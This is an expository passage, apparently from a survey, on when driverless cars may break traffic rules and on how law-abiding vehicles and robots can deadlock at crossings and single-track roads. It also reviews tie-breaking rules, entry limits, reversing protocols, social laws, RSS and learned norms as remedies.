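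But in Germany, stopping can put a vehicle's approval at risk. Under the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, the authorities may approve a vehicle only if its operation impairs neither the safety nor the easy flow of traffic. They must withdraw approval if its operation could later impair either. A fleet that stopped behind every delivery van could lose its approval even if each stop followed the Act. Operators must also prove that a supervisor can release manoeuvres at any time throughout the vehicles' operating area.

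Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, discusses a related requirement to remove a vehicle in the minimal-risk state from the road without delay. Bitkom wants the authorities to interpret this requirement practically and in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

The German procedure works best when a delay does little harm. A supervisor can take a few minutes to assess the van, but the car must respond to an ambulance within seconds. The car therefore still needs its own ranking of rule violations for emergencies, even where the law leaves ordinary exceptions to a person.

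### Should a machine be allowed to break rules?

Many people are uneasy about this, with some reason. A driver who misjudges an exception makes one mistake, but a fleet can repeat it wherever its software runs. Pedestrians and other drivers also rely on machines being predictable. One man told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard when it accelerated as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He had liked the cars better when they followed traffic laws strictly.

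Permission to break rules when they truly conflict can also turn into permission to break them for convenience. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, mention an "assertive" mode announced by Tesla, in which a car may roll through a stop sign. No other norm required the car to keep moving. Another worry is who is responsible when an agent breaks a rule. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver, although a change in the law was coming.

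Those who defend letting the car break rules can reply that in a normative deadlock it will break one whatever its designers do, since forbidding it to cross the line means permitting it to obstruct traffic. They can also point to exceptions in the law. In one American case that Singh and Singh discuss, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the court held that necessity justified the trespass.

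Engineers also can't always tell what strict obedience to the law would require, because rules can conflict and their terms can be vague. In a 2017 case study, Henry Prakken examined how far Dutch traffic law has these and other features that make law hard to program, including exceptions and a dependence on common sense. He then assessed how well three approaches to designing law-abiding vehicles handle these difficulties.

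Still, these replies don't justify every breach that might do some good. Singh and Singh judge a breach by three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a car drives on the wrong side of the road and reports that it was avoiding a collision, an investigator should ask whether a collision was imminent, whether the car believed it was, and whether the manoeuvre was wise. Swerving into heavy oncoming traffic to avoid a scratched bumper would fail the last test. They also argue that an agent has no duty to break a rule if it couldn't have foreseen the harm from following it.

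The objection is strongest when the car has a lawful option, but a designer can then answer it by having the car compare plans only by the norms they break. A fully lawful plan has a total of zero, and no unlawful plan can beat it under any of the four methods. The car could choose the rolling stop over a lawful plan only if the time saved counted in the same sum as the penalties, as achieved goals do in the earthquake planner of Shams and colleagues. Some designers will want that for a rescue vehicle, but a delivery company has much less reason to want it.

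## Why law-abiding vehicles can block one another

A car that never breaks a rule while it has a lawful option will wait for as long as waiting is lawful. This is harmless at a red light, because the light turns green whatever the car does. But if two such cars are each waiting for the other to move, both may wait forever.

### Four cars at an unsigned crossing

Many traffic codes use position to decide who goes first at intersections without lights or signs. In North Carolina, for example, if two vehicles arrive at about the same time, the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on the right, as Denning explains in *Who Has the Right of Way?*

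Suppose four driverless cars arrive together, one from each direction, and all are going straight on. Traffic keeps to the right, so the car from the south has the car from the east on its right. The relation "waits for" then runs as follows:

- The car from the south waits for the car from the east.
- The car from the east waits for the car from the north.
- The car from the north waits for the car from the west.
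- The car from the west waits for the car from the south.

Each of the four cars has another on its right, so they form a closed loop and the traffic deadlocks. Each car can go or wait, which gives 16 joint choices. If yielding means staying back until the car on the right has crossed, any car that goes breaks the rule, so the only lawful joint choice is for all four to wait. No car is in a normative deadlock, since waiting is lawful. But waiting leaves the situation unchanged, so the cars keep waiting.

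A more lenient reading of the rule lets a car go as long as it doesn't get in the way of the car on its right. Seven of the 16 joint choices are then lawful: all four wait, one car goes alone, or two cars from opposite directions go together. But the car from the south can use this permission only if it is sure the car from the east will wait. A cautious car can't be sure, so all four might still wait.

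Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, trace the problem to the fact that priority to the right is not transitive. With a transitive relation such as height, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol, so somebody is always the tallest. Priority to the right ranks each neighbouring pair of cars but can leave the group with no car entitled to go first. Human drivers have the same problem. In a driver-training exercise from IUP, a university in Pennsylvania, cars arrive together at a four-way stop, and the answer given is that the order depends on who grants the right of way first.

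If each of the four approaches has a car waiting with probability 0.5, independently of the others, all four have one, and the crossing deadlocks, in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of cases. With a probability of 0.2, the figure is 0.16%, or one case in 625. Even this small probability matters, because a traffic deadlock doesn't end by itself. If the presence of a car at each approach were redrawn at random every ten seconds, the crossing would deadlock after an average of under three minutes at the higher probability and about an hour and three quarters at the lower. Real arrivals are not independent, since traffic comes in bunches and queues build up, so these figures only show how quickly the risk grows with traffic.

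### Three cars and a left turn

If the car from the west is missing, the car from the north has nobody on its right. It goes first, then the car from the east, then the car from the south. Whichever car is missing, three cars all going straight on never deadlock.

Three cars at an unsigned crossing can block one another if one of them is turning. Viana, Caetano and colleagues (2018), in *Governance in Adaptive Normative Multiagent Systems for the Internet of Smart Things*, describe such a case under the Brazilian traffic code. The pink and yellow cars are going straight on. The pink car must yield to the yellow car on its right, and the yellow car must yield to the red car on its right. The red car has nobody on its right, but it is turning left, and Article 38 of the code requires a turning driver to yield to oncoming vehicles. The red car must therefore wait for the oncoming pink car, so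 none of the three can go.

Viana and colleagues write that the code doesn't cover this situation. They get the cars moving by giving them different attitudes to norms, which means one car has to break the law to free the others. The yellow car is "rebellious" and ignores the rules, and the other two let it pass.

Left turns can make this kind of loop much more common. Suppose each approach has a car with probability 0.2, and a quarter of the cars turn left while the rest go straight on. Exactly three approaches have a car in 2.56% of cases. Those three cars form the Brazilian loop if the one with nobody on its right turns left and the other two go straight on, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾ × ¾, or about 14%. The three-car loop therefore occurs in 0.36% of all cases, about seven times as often as four cars all going straight on (0.05%).

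### Three mechanisms

The cars at the crossing are in a priority cycle, in which each waits because of a rule even though the road in front of them is empty. Vehicles can also block one another physically, or because of how their collision-avoidance software works. The three cases look alike from outside, since every vehicle has stopped, but they differ in what would end them.

| Mechanism | What holds the vehicles | What one vehicle could do to end it |
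|---|---|---|
| Priority cycle | a rule about who goes first | enter the empty crossing |
| Gridlock | road space that other vehicles occupy | reverse, if there is room behind it |
| Safety-filter standstill | a collision constraint that cancels the pull towards the goal | move sideways |

### Gridlock and Coffman's conditions

The four conditions for a traffic deadlock that Müller applied to warehouse vehicles come from *System Deadlocks*, a survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani of deadlocks in computer operating systems. Its first figure shows traffic moving round the edges of a square, with a car blocking the way at each corner. All four conditions hold in this jam: two cars cannot share a space, a car cannot leave its space until it gets the next one, nobody removes cars from the road, and all the way round the square, each car occupies the space that the car behind it needs. Each condition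 is necessary, so a designer can prevent gridlock by ruling out any one of them.

Coffman and colleagues also detect gridlock by finding a closed loop of arrows, but they draw the arrows between spaces, whereas Cheng and colleagues draw them between vehicles. A loop between spaces proves a traffic deadlock if every space is unique. If a car could use any of several equivalent spaces, such as either of two lanes, a loop shows only that deadlock is possible, because one of those lanes may clear and let the car through. A monitor that treated every loop on a multi-lane road as a deadlock would therefore raise false alarms.

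Their analysis also shows that deadlock can become inevitable while vehicles are still moving. Two computer programs may both be running normally when it becomes certain that each will end up holding what the other needs. Similarly, two cars that enter a long single-track road from opposite ends can drive freely for a while, but one of them will have to reverse. Aoki and Rajkumar (2022) point out in *A-DRIVE* that such a stretch can be too long for the cars' sensors and radio links to cover, so the cars may not detect each other until both are on it.

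Software can create a similar circle by reserving empty space. In some proposed systems, cars reserve their path through a junction before they enter. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes two cars in the same lane. The car in front can't get a reservation at first, because its path conflicts with those of cars already confirmed. The car behind it wants a different path and gets a reservation. The front car's path now conflicts with this new reservation, so it must wait for the car behind, which can't get past it.

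Permissions can cause deadlock in the same way as reservations. In the protocol in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019), a car needs a grant from every other car involved before crossing, and each car can give only one grant at a time. If several cars ask at once, each may receive some of the grants it needs and wait for the rest. The junction is empty, as in a priority cycle, but all four of Coffman's conditions hold for the grants.

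### Two robots that stop face to face

The third mechanism needs neither a right-of-way rule nor a crowded road. It arises from control barrier functions, a common way of preventing collisions between robots. A control barrier function is a number h, calculated from the robots' positions, that is zero or positive as long as they are safe. For two robots a distance D apart with a required safety margin Dₛ, a simple choice is

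h = D² − Dₛ²

The software then requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer sets. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The robots may approach each other quickly while h is large, must slow down as it shrinks, and may not come any closer once it reaches zero.

Each robot also has an ordinary controller that steers it straight towards its goal, faster when the goal is far away. At every moment, the safety software takes the controller's velocity and finds the closest one that satisfies the constraint. The software is a supervisor for continuous motion and, like the filter on a trained policy, corrects one move at a time.

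Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed what happens when two such robots meet head-on. They split the constraint equally between the robots, so each may approach the other at no more than

γ(D² − Dₛ²) / 4D

With a margin of 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance between the robots | Highest approach speed for each |
|---|---|
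| 10 m | 2.48 m/s |
| 5 m | 1.20 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

Suppose the robots start 10 metres apart, and each has its goal 12 metres ahead, 2 metres beyond the other's starting point. The first robot's controller sets a speed of 0.1 metres per second for every metre left to its goal, and the second robot's controller sets half that. The meeting has three phases:

1. Both robots drive at the speeds their controllers set, 1.2 and 0.6 m/s at first. The limits are higher than this, so the safety software changes nothing.
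2. When the robots are about 3.4 metres apart, the limit falls below the faster robot's speed. The software slows this robot, while the other continues as before.
3. At about 2.3 metres, the limit holds back the slower robot too. From here h shrinks by 63% every second. After five more seconds, the robots are within 2 centimetres of the margin and have almost stopped.

The first robot is then about 6.5 metres from its goal and the second about 8.5. Their controllers still set speeds of about 0.65 and 0.43 m/s straight ahead, but the constraint cancels both.

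Either robot could safely move aside, but the software picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the controller sets, which has no sideways component. Adding a sideways component would take the result further from the controller's velocity, so the closest permitted velocity is zero.

Grover and colleagues proved that if both robots and both goals lie on one line, and each goal lies beyond the other robot's starting point, the robots get stuck in this way however strong their controllers are. Making one robot drive harder toward its goal therefore doesn't help. They also proved that three identical robots get stuck when they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side.

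An earlier version of the work, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, describes the stuck states themselves. For two robots, such states exist for any safety margin, and all of them lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are exactly the margin apart. If they were further apart, they would still have room to move. In a stuck state, two terms balance like forces:

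pull towards the goal + push away from the other robot = 0

The push adjusts until it matches the pull, as in a compressed spring. With more robots, each one's pull balances the combined push of all the robots exactly the margin away from it. The number of possible arrangements grows from 4 with three robots to 18 with four.

The stuck states of two robots have measure zero, so a randomly chosen pair of positions has zero probability of being one of them. A small random push will therefore dislodge the robots. Grover and colleagues warn, however, that the push does not guarantee the robots will stay free, because the same software then resumes control and may lead them back into a stuck state.

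Deadlock can also occur outside simulation. In a test with two real wheeled robots, the standstill occurred only if the robots faced each other perfectly. Sensor noise made this hard to arrange, so testing a remedy required placing the robots in the stuck position. Three real robots, however, did get stuck, and someone had to intervene by hand. Stuck states can be rare among all possible positions, yet robots can still end up in them from many starting points. A car is also less able to move aside than a robot on an open floor, particularly between two rows of parked cars.

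### Anticipation in a simulated junction

Traffic engineers met the problem in simulations when there were almost no driverless cars. Doniec, Espié and colleagues (2006), in *Traffic Simulation at Junction*, wanted simulated drivers to behave like real ones, so no central program decided who could enter the junction. Each driver considered up to four conflicting vehicles, judged who had priority in each conflict, and chose "go" or "stop" from a table of payoffs. The judgement depended on the highway code, but also on impatience, who was already in the way and who had begun to move off.

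This gave realistic traffic but led to deadlocks, particularly when many vehicles turned left. In heavy traffic, drivers entered the junction and stopped in the middle, where they blocked one another. The number of deadlocks rose quickly with the number of vehicles per hour.

Doniec and colleagues then added a step before each decision. The driver works out which vehicles are blocking which others and when each will be able to move. A vehicle might be free for the next four time steps, blocked for three and then free again. The driver recalculates these times for each action it could take, given that action's consequences. If an action would leave the driver permanently unable to move, the program deletes it. With the same traffic on the same roads, this removed nearly all the deadlocks.

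Drivers sometimes have to break traffic rules to avoid blocking one another. For example, two vehicles turning left from opposite directions are supposed to drive round each other, but two trucks that try this get stuck. But Doniec and colleagues blame rule-breaking for the jams in their simulation, because drivers who entered without priority filled the middle of the junction. They think real drivers seldom get into such jams because they anticipate them. The simulation is therefore good evidence that foresight prevents gridlock, but it doesn't show how often strictly law-abiding cars would block one another, because its drivers didn't strictly obey the rules.

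### Why a better planner in each car is not enough

Building norms and foresight into cars often prevents gridlock. A car that predicts it would be stranded in the middle of a junction can lawfully stay behind the line, which helps even if the other drivers don't plan ahead.

Building the right-of-way rule into each car's planner does not prevent deadlock at the four-way crossing. Under the strict reading of the rule, a filter removes "go" from the car's options. A norm-trained car has learned that going violates the rule and waiting does not, so it waits. A car that searches ahead finds a penalty in every plan where it enters before the car on its right, and none in waiting. Searching further ahead only produces a longer plan of waiting. Each planner works correctly, and the fault lies in the rule the cars share, which lets none of them go first.

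A designer could let each car weigh the violation against the delay, using weights like those for the car behind the delivery van. Each car would then enter once it had waited long enough. But four cars that ran the same software and arrived together would also enter together, brake to avoid a collision and stop in the middle, turning a priority cycle into gridlock. Li and colleagues mention both outcomes for this crossing, one where no car enters and one where all the cars get stuck inside.

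Sometimes the rule is adequate, but the cars make wrong predictions about one another. Aoki and Rajkumar give the example of two cars at a junction where the first to arrive goes first. Suppose each car's position estimate lags slightly behind its true position. Each car then records its own arrival as later than it was, concludes that the other car was first, and waits for it.

Li and colleagues' model can produce a similar misunderstanding. It makes one car in each pair the leader, based first on distance, then on priority to the right, then on priority for the car going straight. Drivers can't judge small differences in distance, so a pair may end up without a leader. Both cars then act as followers, and a follower prepares for the worst thing the other car could do. Li and colleagues also report on an older model in which cars could choose only "go" or "stop". With six vehicles, almost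 half of its simulation runs ended in deadlock.

Better predictions can get the cars moving, but sometimes a car breaks the rules as a result. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, a car without right-of-way rules in its software watched a second car follow those rules and give way to a third. The first car inferred that the second had a cautious driver and drove on ahead of it. No car got stuck, but the second car had priority and should have gone first.

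Prediction alone cannot coordinate identical cars. Under the lenient reading of the rule, a car may go if it predicts that the car on its right will wait. If all four cars make this prediction, all four go, and the prediction is false. If all four predict that the others will go, all four wait, and the prediction is again false. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) concludes that cars cannot rule out such a standstill with deterministic choices alone and need some randomness. This argument holds only if nothing distinguishes the cars. Four cars with the same program and the same view of the crossing will always do the same thing, but a compass direction, a message or a random delay is enough to make one act differently.

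## Designing right-of-way rules that keep traffic moving

The four cars at the unsigned crossing wait because their shared rule gives none of them priority. A designer can add a rule that decides who goes first, limit how many cars enter the crossing, or have cars back out once they have blocked one another. Trying these remedies in that order makes sense because reversing takes the most time.

### Breaking ties

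Suppose the rulebook gains one sentence: when cars are waiting on all four approaches, the car from the north may go without yielding to the car on its right. In defeasible deontic logic, this is a permission that overrides the duty to yield, like the permission to turn right at a red light. The car from the north no longer waits for the car from the west, and three relations remain:

- The car from the east waits for the car from the north.
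- The car from the south waits for the car from the east.
- The car from the west waits for the car from the south.

The designer can check that no loop is left by numbering the north car 1, the east car 2, the south car 3 and the west car 4. Each car now waits only for a car with a lower number, so following the waits from car to car never leads back to the start, and there is no priority cycle. Any set of right-of-way rules is free of loops if the designer can number the cars so that each waits only for cars with lower numbers.

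The new sentence still doesn't apply to the three-car loop with a left turn, because one approach is empty there. It can also cause starvation, where one road user waits for ever while others keep moving. If another car pulls up from the north as soon as the first one leaves, all four approaches have a car again, and the northern car goes again. The other three wait for as long as cars keep arriving that way.

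Rotating the exemption solves this problem when all four approaches have steady queues. The exemption passes to the next approach each time a car uses it, so each approach gets one turn in four. But rotation doesn't help when only the north and east approaches have traffic. The ordinary rule then applies, and a steady stream from the north keeps the car from the east waiting.

A better rule ranks the cars by how long they have waited at the line and uses the rotating order only to break exact ties. This puts all the cars in a single order, so no loop can form, whichever way the cars turn. It also prevents starvation, because later arrivals rank lower, so at most three cars, one from each of the other approaches, can cross ahead of any given car.

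The cars have to agree on the arrival times despite small errors in position. They can do this by broadcasting the times they recorded, so that every car derives the same order from the same numbers, even if the times are slightly wrong.

### Limiting who enters

Tie-breaking settles which car may go first, but cars can still fill the crossing and block one another inside it. Suppose the crossing is divided into four cells, each big enough for one car. Cars keep to the right, and each goes straight through two cells.

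| Car from | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| South | south-east | north-east |
| East | north-east | north-west |
| North | north-west | south-west |
| West | south-west | south-east |

Each car's second cell is another car's first cell. If four cars enter together, each occupies the cell that another needs next, and they are in gridlock.

Now suppose a car may enter only if fewer than three cars are inside and there is room for it beyond the crossing. Any car in its second cell can then leave. If all the cars inside are in their first cells, at least one has an empty cell directly ahead and can move into it, because the four cells form a ring and at most three are occupied. Some car can therefore always move. Each car needs one move to reach its second cell and one to leave, so three cars clear the crossing in at most six moves.

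Cars need room beyond the crossing. If a queue from the next junction blocks the exits, a car in its second cell can't leave, and it holds up the car that needs that cell. Each car needs its own space there, because two cars from the same approach use the same exit.

The argument extends to left turns if turning cars go round the middle through three cells, as on a roundabout. The argument fails if they cut the corner, because a car turning left from the south must then go directly from the south-east cell to the north-west cell, and a car turning left from the north must do the reverse. These two cars can block each other even though half the crossing is empty.

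Cars also have to enter one at a time, because if two drivers each count two cars inside and enter together, the crossing fills up. Controlling entry therefore requires either the ranking from the tie-breaking rule or a signal that counts the cars.

### Backing out

Neither rule helps on a single-track road too long for the cars to see each other before they enter, or when a car stops past its line because of a fault. For these cases Aoki and Rajkumar designed A-DRIVE, a protocol in which blocked cars work out who must reverse. It has three rules:

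1. A car inside the shared stretch goes before a car outside it.
2. If both are inside, the car for which reversing is harder goes first.
3. If both are outside, random numbers decide.

A car's "yielding cost" measures how hard it is for the car to reverse. It is a weighted sum of the distance to the nearest passing place and the number of cars behind it. Suppose each metre adds 1 and each car behind adds 20. Car A is 30 metres from a passing place and has two cars behind it, so its yielding cost is 70. Car B is 45 metres from one and has no cars behind it, so its yielding cost is 45. Car B reverses because its yielding cost is lower, even though it has further to go.

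Cars with radio exchange these numbers. When a human driver or a car without radio is involved, each automated car waits for a time proportional to its number, plus a small random amount, and then reverses. Cars that can back up easily do so first, and the others can go through. But cameras can show only whether any cars are behind, not how many, so car A's number falls to 50. The random part of the wait may then be enough to make it reverse first, towards its two followers.

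Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a single-track lane 10 to 100 metres long, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour from each side. They compared A-DRIVE with a fixed rule that always made cars from one direction give way. In light traffic the two performed similarly. In heavier traffic A-DRIVE had shorter average and worst-case delays, because the fixed rule could leave cars on the low-priority side waiting for a very long time. On long stretches, some of those cars had to reverse several times.

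The fixed rule is a weak baseline because it is inherently prone to starvation. The results confirm that a fixed order performs poorly, but they don't show how A-DRIVE compares with a rule that lets the longest-waiting car go first. The simulations also assumed that passing places never fill up.

### Social laws

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied the general problem in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law forbids every agent from taking certain actions in certain states. The law is useful if each agent that obeys it can still reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail by allowing too much, so that agents get in one another's way, or by forbidding too much. For example, a law against ever entering a crossing would prevent every collision there, but agents that need to cross could not reach their goals.

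Their simplest example is a traffic law for robots on a square grid. All the robots move one cell every step along a single closed loop that passes through every cell. They never collide because they all move at once in the same direction, and each robot eventually reaches every cell. Journeys can be long. On a 10 by 10 grid, a robot whose goal is the cell just behind it travels 99 steps. The law works even if every cell is full, because no robot waits for the next cell to become empty. Cars need an empty cell ahead of them before they can move, so the entry rule has to keep one cell free.

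Finding a good law automatically is hard. A law either allows or forbids each action in each state, so 50 state-action pairs give about 10¹⁵ possible laws. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues note in *Rules of the Road* (2020) that Shoham and Tennenholtz proved the general problem NP-complete. In practice, people write right-of-way rules by hand and can then use a program to check them for faults.

Erez Karpas, Alexander Shleyfman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed such a check in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (2017). STRIPS is a standard language for planning problems, in which each action has preconditions and effects. A law is robust if agents can each plan as though they were alone and all their plans still succeed when carried out together, however the steps of different agents interleave. The check turns the search for a counterexample into an ordinary planning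 problem. Any solution is a sequence of events in which the law fails, and if no solution exists, the law is robust for that starting situation.

The designer can mark some preconditions as ones that an agent waits for, such as "the car on my right has gone" at the crossing. A car that arrives too early then waits, but the program also has to check for deadlock, where all the unfinished agents are waiting. Under plain priority to the right, it would find a deadlock as soon as four cars reached their lines, but it would find none with the tie-breaking rule added.

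### Behavioural contracts

A social law applies to everyone, so each car can rely on the others to follow it. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, express this as a contract in which each car guarantees certain behaviour, assuming that the others do the same. They argue that this structure also helps assign blame when something goes wrong.

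Cai and colleagues extended the idea to a full protocol for cars on a grid of streets. At each time step it works as follows:

1. Cars further ahead decide before the cars behind them.
2. Each car picks the action it intends to take from a ranked list of ten rules, with safety and traffic law at the top.
3. If a lane change would conflict with another car's intention, the car sends that car a request. Each car counts the time steps since it last made progress, and the highest count wins. ID numbers break ties.
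4. A car that receives a request and loses must brake as hard as it can. A car may change lanes only if it has won and the move is safe.

The safety proof relies on a backup plan of braking to a complete stop. If every car can do this safely at the start, and no car ever takes an action that would prevent itself or another car from doing so, then every car can still stop safely after each step, and collisions are impossible however dense the traffic is.

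Preventing collisions doesn't guarantee that traffic moves, so Cai and colleagues also proved that every car eventually reaches its destination. This second proof holds only in sparse traffic. If the smallest loop of road has M cells, not counting junctions, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars. With a smallest loop of 40 cells, that means at most 38 cars, even in a network of thousands of cells. As at the crossing, the limit keeps traffic moving because a loop that can't fill up always has a gap for a car to move into. Cai and colleagues note that the limit is conservative because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of cars and destinations.

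The proofs also assume that messages never fail, that no street has more than two lanes in each direction, and that traffic lights control every junction. The protocol therefore uses waiting counts only to settle lane changes, and doesn't decide who goes first at an unsigned crossing.

In 100 simulated runs on each of three maps, no cars collided, and none became deadlocked even in traffic above the sparse limit. Within the 250 time steps of a run, 77%, 36% and 43% of the cars reached their destinations on the three maps. Because new cars kept joining until the end, many had little time to finish, and we can't tell from these percentages whether every car would have arrived eventually.

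### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Intel's Mobileye division proposed another set of shared rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS. It is meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, list its rules:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
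4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.
6. When changing lanes, do not wait for ever for a perfect gap.

They translated rules 1, 2, 3 and 6 into a deontic logic and judged the other two too vague to formalize. The logic derives obligations from the value of possible futures. An action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other road users do, and a car ought to bring something about if all its optimal actions guarantee it.

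Rule 3 is incomplete. It forbids cars to take the right of way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so four cars can wait forever without breaking it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty that somebody must receive the right of way. This duty falls on the group, since no single car can fulfil it. The four waiting cars now break a norm, but the duty doesn't specify which car should go. The designer still needs a tie-breaking rule.

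The obvious translation of rule 3 can also require a car to do something beyond its control. Under this translation, a car must either stay back or have the right of way from everyone else. If the car skids on a wet road and can't stay back, the logic leaves only the second option, so the car has a duty to make all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this by separating the ban on taking the right of way from the group's duty to grant it.

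Rule 6 is in tension with rule 3, because a car that may not wait for a perfect gap sometimes has to push in. The two rules are compatible only if each of the car's optimal actions leaves open a future in which the car goes without having the right of way. The car must then avoid that future through a later choice. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this result counter-intuitive, and the property is awkward for an engineer to build in.

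Their most serious objection is that RSS in effect allows cars to help cause accidents between others. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for potential collisions that involve itself. But a car that brakes repeatedly may force the car behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. RSS allows the first car not to refrain from contributing to this accident, and in this logic, refraining from refraining from an action is the same as doing it.

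The formal result is narrower than the example, because in this logic a car "sees to" an accident only if its action guarantees one. Repeated braking only makes an accident more likely. RSS does have a gap here, but closing it would require a rule about risk, and the formula has no such rule.

RSS also promises only safety. As Cai and colleagues note, it gives no guarantee that cars make progress.

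### Rules that vehicles learn

Vehicles can also develop a right-of-way rule without a designer. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated junction where cars learned by trial and error whether to go or stop when they met. Each car lost 6 points if both went, while a car that went when the other stopped gained 5. The penalty for stopping grew the longer a car had waited, and cars that left passed on their experience to new cars travelling in the same direction.

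With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars learned to go and east–west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the opposite rule emerged in the other 492. Either rule works as long as every car follows the same one, so chance decided between them. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, its cars got priority, which keeps the average delay lower. After Mashayekhi and colleagues reversed the traffic pattern, the cars learned the opposite rule in about 6,000 time steps, compared with 25,000 for the first rule. The cars collided often while learning, so this training should also be done in a simulator.

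The learned rule sets a fixed order of priority, so it can keep cars on the quieter road waiting too long. To prevent this, the researchers gave the cars a form of "guilt" that made going less attractive when the other car had been delayed much more. Cars with priority gradually learned to yield, and the number of cars with the longest delay, six time steps, fell from 650 to 425.

The average trip took 19.98 time steps, compared with 19 for a trip without delay. The average was 24.53 with a traffic light that responded to arriving cars and 22.65 with an earlier learning method that used a central program. These figures come from cars that stop instantly and have access to one another's accumulated delays. The payoffs are also unsuitable for real roads. By the sixth time step of waiting, the penalty for stopping is as large as the penalty for a collision. This gets the cars moving, but a carmaker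 could not defend treating the two as equally bad.

Shields can protect cars while they learn, but a single shield for a whole group has to cover every combination of the cars' positions. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent its own shield, which relies on the guarantees of the other agents' shields. In two case studies, this cut the computation from hours to seconds. However, shields that only prevent collisions still allow a standstill, as the single car's shield did on the private road.

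### Robots that resolve a standstill themselves

Two recent methods deal with the face-to-face standstills that barrier functions can cause. Both act before the robots stop and normally don't need a coordinator.

Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, start from the observation that such standstills come from symmetry. Suppose two robots of length l are both a distance d from a doorway. To get through without a collision, the first must cover d + l in the time the second takes to cover d. Its speed must therefore be at least

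1 + l/d

times the speed of the other. At five lengths from the door, a difference of 20% is enough, but at one length the first robot must be twice as fast. The software requires this factor of two and, when an encounter looks too symmetrical, changes both speeds by the smallest total amount that achieves it. If the robots are moving at 1.0 and 0.9 metres per second, the first speeds up to 1.16 and the second slows to 0.58. Neither has to leave its path.

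If the speeds are exactly equal, two changes are equally small. The robots, like the four identical cars, then need something to tell them apart, which a central auction provides.

In simulated doorways, junctions and hallways, this method caused no collisions or deadlocks. Three methods with no way of handling deadlock got stuck every time. The other methods that could handle it didn't get stuck either, so this method's advantage is smoother movement. At the doorway, its robots strayed an average of 9 centimetres from their preferred paths, compared with 1.87 metres for robots that used random pushes. Chandra and colleagues guarantee safety and progress only locally and only for certain layouts. They also tested the method on small cars, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one.

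*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) changes the robots' direction instead. A stuck robot is pulled towards its goal and pushed away from another robot along the same line, so the software temporarily shifts the goal to one side. An earlier method did this from the start, which caused needless detours. The newer method increases the shift gradually as a measure of collision risk rises, so robots drive straight until they come close to one another.

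When four simulated robots tried to swap places across a square, ordinary safety software left them stuck in the middle after about 70 time steps. Both methods with a remedy for deadlock got them to their goals, and the new method was faster. In tests with up to 12 robots, the new method also brought them closer to their goals within 500 time steps. Four real robots then swapped places around a fifth that stood still in the centre, while a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

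Zhang and colleagues prove that their robots never come to rest in a stuck position, but the theorem excludes head-on starts, in which a robot's goal lies exactly in line with another robot. In those cases, the robot stops and slowly turns its shifted goal until it no longer lines up with the other robot. The theorem also covers only robots at rest, so it doesn't rule out livelock.

### Road users who do not follow the protocol

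Most of these guarantees depend on everyone following the rules. A human driver who doesn't know the tie-breaking rule may wait or go at the wrong time. The proofs by Cai and colleagues don't cover pedestrians, cyclists or faulty sensors. Even one driver who cuts in too closely can make the backup plan of the car behind unsafe.

Entry control can allow for some intruders. If the limit is two cars instead of three, one driver can ignore it and the crossing still has an empty cell. The limit must drop by one for each further intruder, so with two intruders only one law-abiding car may enter at a time. The intruders also need room to leave, which the rule can't ensure because they ignore it.

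Rules that favour the car with the longest wait reward false reports. A car that exaggerates its waiting time goes first under the protocol of Cai and colleagues, and cars that feel "guilt" yield to it. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume that cars report truthfully. A roadside sensor that records arrivals would remove the need to trust these reports, but it would also bring back a central device that can fail.

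When a robot meets a person, Chandra and colleagues have the robot create the whole difference in speed. If the person is faster, the robot slows to half their speed. If the person is slower, it speeds up to twice their speed, or as close to that as it can get. Suppose a person walks at 1.0 metres per second and the robot is moving at 1.1, with a top speed of 1.5. The robot can't reach the required 2.0, so it would do better to slow to 0.5.

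A-DRIVE also works with human drivers, because a car that has waited long enough will reverse no matter what the other driver does. This clears the road, but a driver who refuses to reverse always gets to go first, even when there is an empty passing place just behind them.

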